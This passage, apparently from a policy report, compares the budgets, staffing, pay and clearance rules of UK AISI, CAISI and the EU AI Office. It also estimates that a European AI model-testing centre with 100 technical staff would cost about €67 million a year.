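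The case law is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems. The Commission can already restrict or withdraw models on the European market, so a centre can do without that power if its results are good enough to support the Commission's decision and a procedure forces the Commission to answer quickly. This makes legal protection a better reason for choosing an agency than its power to make decisions.

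### Staff and budgets

| Body | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million a year planned until 2029/30; an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISI | $10 million in fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Less than a third of AISI's (July 2026) |
| AI Office | The AI Act sets no amount | More than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) |

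The British budget figure comes from DSIT (2025), the science department that ran AISI until July 2026. The planned £60 million a year was meant only to maintain existing work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the additional £120 million but doesn't specify the period. If it covers three years, AISI will have about £100 million a year. The staff figure is AISI's own. The New York Times puts the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, so either its number was out of date or the two sources count staff differently.

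*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) is the source for CAISI's 2027 budget request and gives its current budget as $11 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. Transformer's figure is about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan. These differences explain why ABC News describes CAISI's budget as an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts it at about a sixth. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need nearly $100 million.

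The AI Office's numbers are harder to compare because most of its staff don't test models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work* that Henna Virkkunen gave the June figures in reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, which could mean as few as about 21 people. They also have to read Model Reports, write guidance and run investigations, so even fewer are free to test models.

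On 31 July AP reported that the Office was gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies. They were probably not all additions to the safety unit, because tportal counted 37 officials in the unit at almost the same time and the New York Times still put it at about 40 in late September. AP may have described the existing team as new, or the recruits may have gone elsewhere in the Office.

The AI Office has grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission announced that it would have more than 140 staff, and confirmed that number two years later. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission expected no additional money for the Office in the EU budget for 2021 to 2027. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit,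 not counting a testing centre.

### Pay, nationality and clearance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. It exceeds civil service pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only, or about £21,600, which brings the package to roughly £167,000.

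Some AISI staff turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. No public body can match that pay, so AISI offers early access to models, influence on government, and a "tour of duty" that people can leave after a few years. Salaries still have to be high enough that an engineer with a family can afford to take the job.

CFG argues that bureaucracy and low salaries have left the AI Office with mostly junior recruits. However, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions early hires from Google, Oxford and AISI, and 27 technology specialists recruited in two rounds. This suggests the EU can attract good people when it makes a real effort, but may struggle to do so on a larger scale.

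Making the centre an EU agency would not by itself free it from the Commission's staff rules and pay scales, which also apply to almost all agencies. The European Central Bank sets its own pay, and legislators could write a similar exception for an AI centre, but other agencies would soon ask for one too. A consortium or an institute run by willing states would have more freedom. EU salaries are more competitive than they look before tax, because they are exempt from national income tax, although staff pay a separate EU tax.

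EU staff normally have to be citizens of a member state, though the employer can make exceptions. AISI may hire people of any nationality, but the advertised job requires security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years. The head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is an American who joined after studying at Harvard, so the residence rule apparently allows exceptions. A European centre should also make exceptions, since many of the best testers are British or American.

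Security clearance can take six to 18 months, according to CFG. If the centre made everyone wait for it, a person hired in January 2027 might not start until July 2028. The EU would do better to let staff start with public models and ordinary tests, and reserve classified work for a cleared group of perhaps 15 people. National authorities do the vetting for EU institutions, so the centre would need member states to promise quick decisions.

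### Computing

Much of the centre's computing would happen on the developers' machines. To test a model through a company's interface, the centre would need a large budget for tokens but hardly any chips. It would need some chips of its own to run open-weight models, study how models work internally, and operate the simulated networks.

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, though it doesn't own the machines. Priority matters because a team that has a new model for two weeks can't wait a month for its turn. The EU and its member states already share publicly funded supercomputers, so they could give a centre the same right without buying much new equipment. A high-security data centre for the weights of unreleased models would be a separate project, which CFG expects to take years.

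### What a centre of 100 technical staff would cost

The estimate below is for a normal year, after the centre has finished hiring. It uses exchange rates of £1 = €1.15 and $1 = €0.86.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 people at an average of €150,000, plus 30% for pensions and social insurance | €19.5 million |
| Other staff | 40 people in law, security and administration at €90,000, plus 30% | €4.7 million |
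| Use of companies' models | 20 models, four kinds of risk, 1,000 long attempts for each, €200 per attempt | €16.0 million |
| Rented chips | 256 chips at €3 an hour, all year | €6.7 million |
| Test networks and human trials | Eight networks at €500,000 and two trials at €2 million | €8.0 million |
| Offices, secure rooms and travel | €25,000 for each of the 140 staff | €3.5 million |
| Reserve | 15% of the items above | €8.8 million |
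| **Total** | | **About €67 million** |

The average technical salary is about a quarter above the middle of AISI's range, to help a new institution compete for staff. The price per attempt is between €144 and €369, the costs of AISI's runs on its hardest network with OpenAI's two newest models. The costs of networks, trials, chips and offices are rough guesses. The total excludes grants to other researchers, a high-security data centre and the AI Office's own technical team.

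The centre would cost €67 million a year, about as much as AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million (€69 million). The match is partly coincidental, because AISI's budget also covers policy staff and more than £15 million in grants. The centre's cost would be less than 0.04% of the EU's annual budget of roughly €190 billion. If five willing states shared it equally, each would pay about €13 million.

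Doubling the average technical salary to €300,000 would raise the total to only about €90 million. If companies let the centre use their models for free, the total would fall to about €49 million, but the centre would depend on those companies for its most important input.

The largest uncertainty in the cost is how much computing each attempt uses. The centre would cost about €233 million a year with ten times the token budget for every attempt, or about €84 million if only one attempt in ten used the larger budget. The centre could run cheap tests on every model to find worrying abilities, then spend most of its money on measuring those abilities properly.
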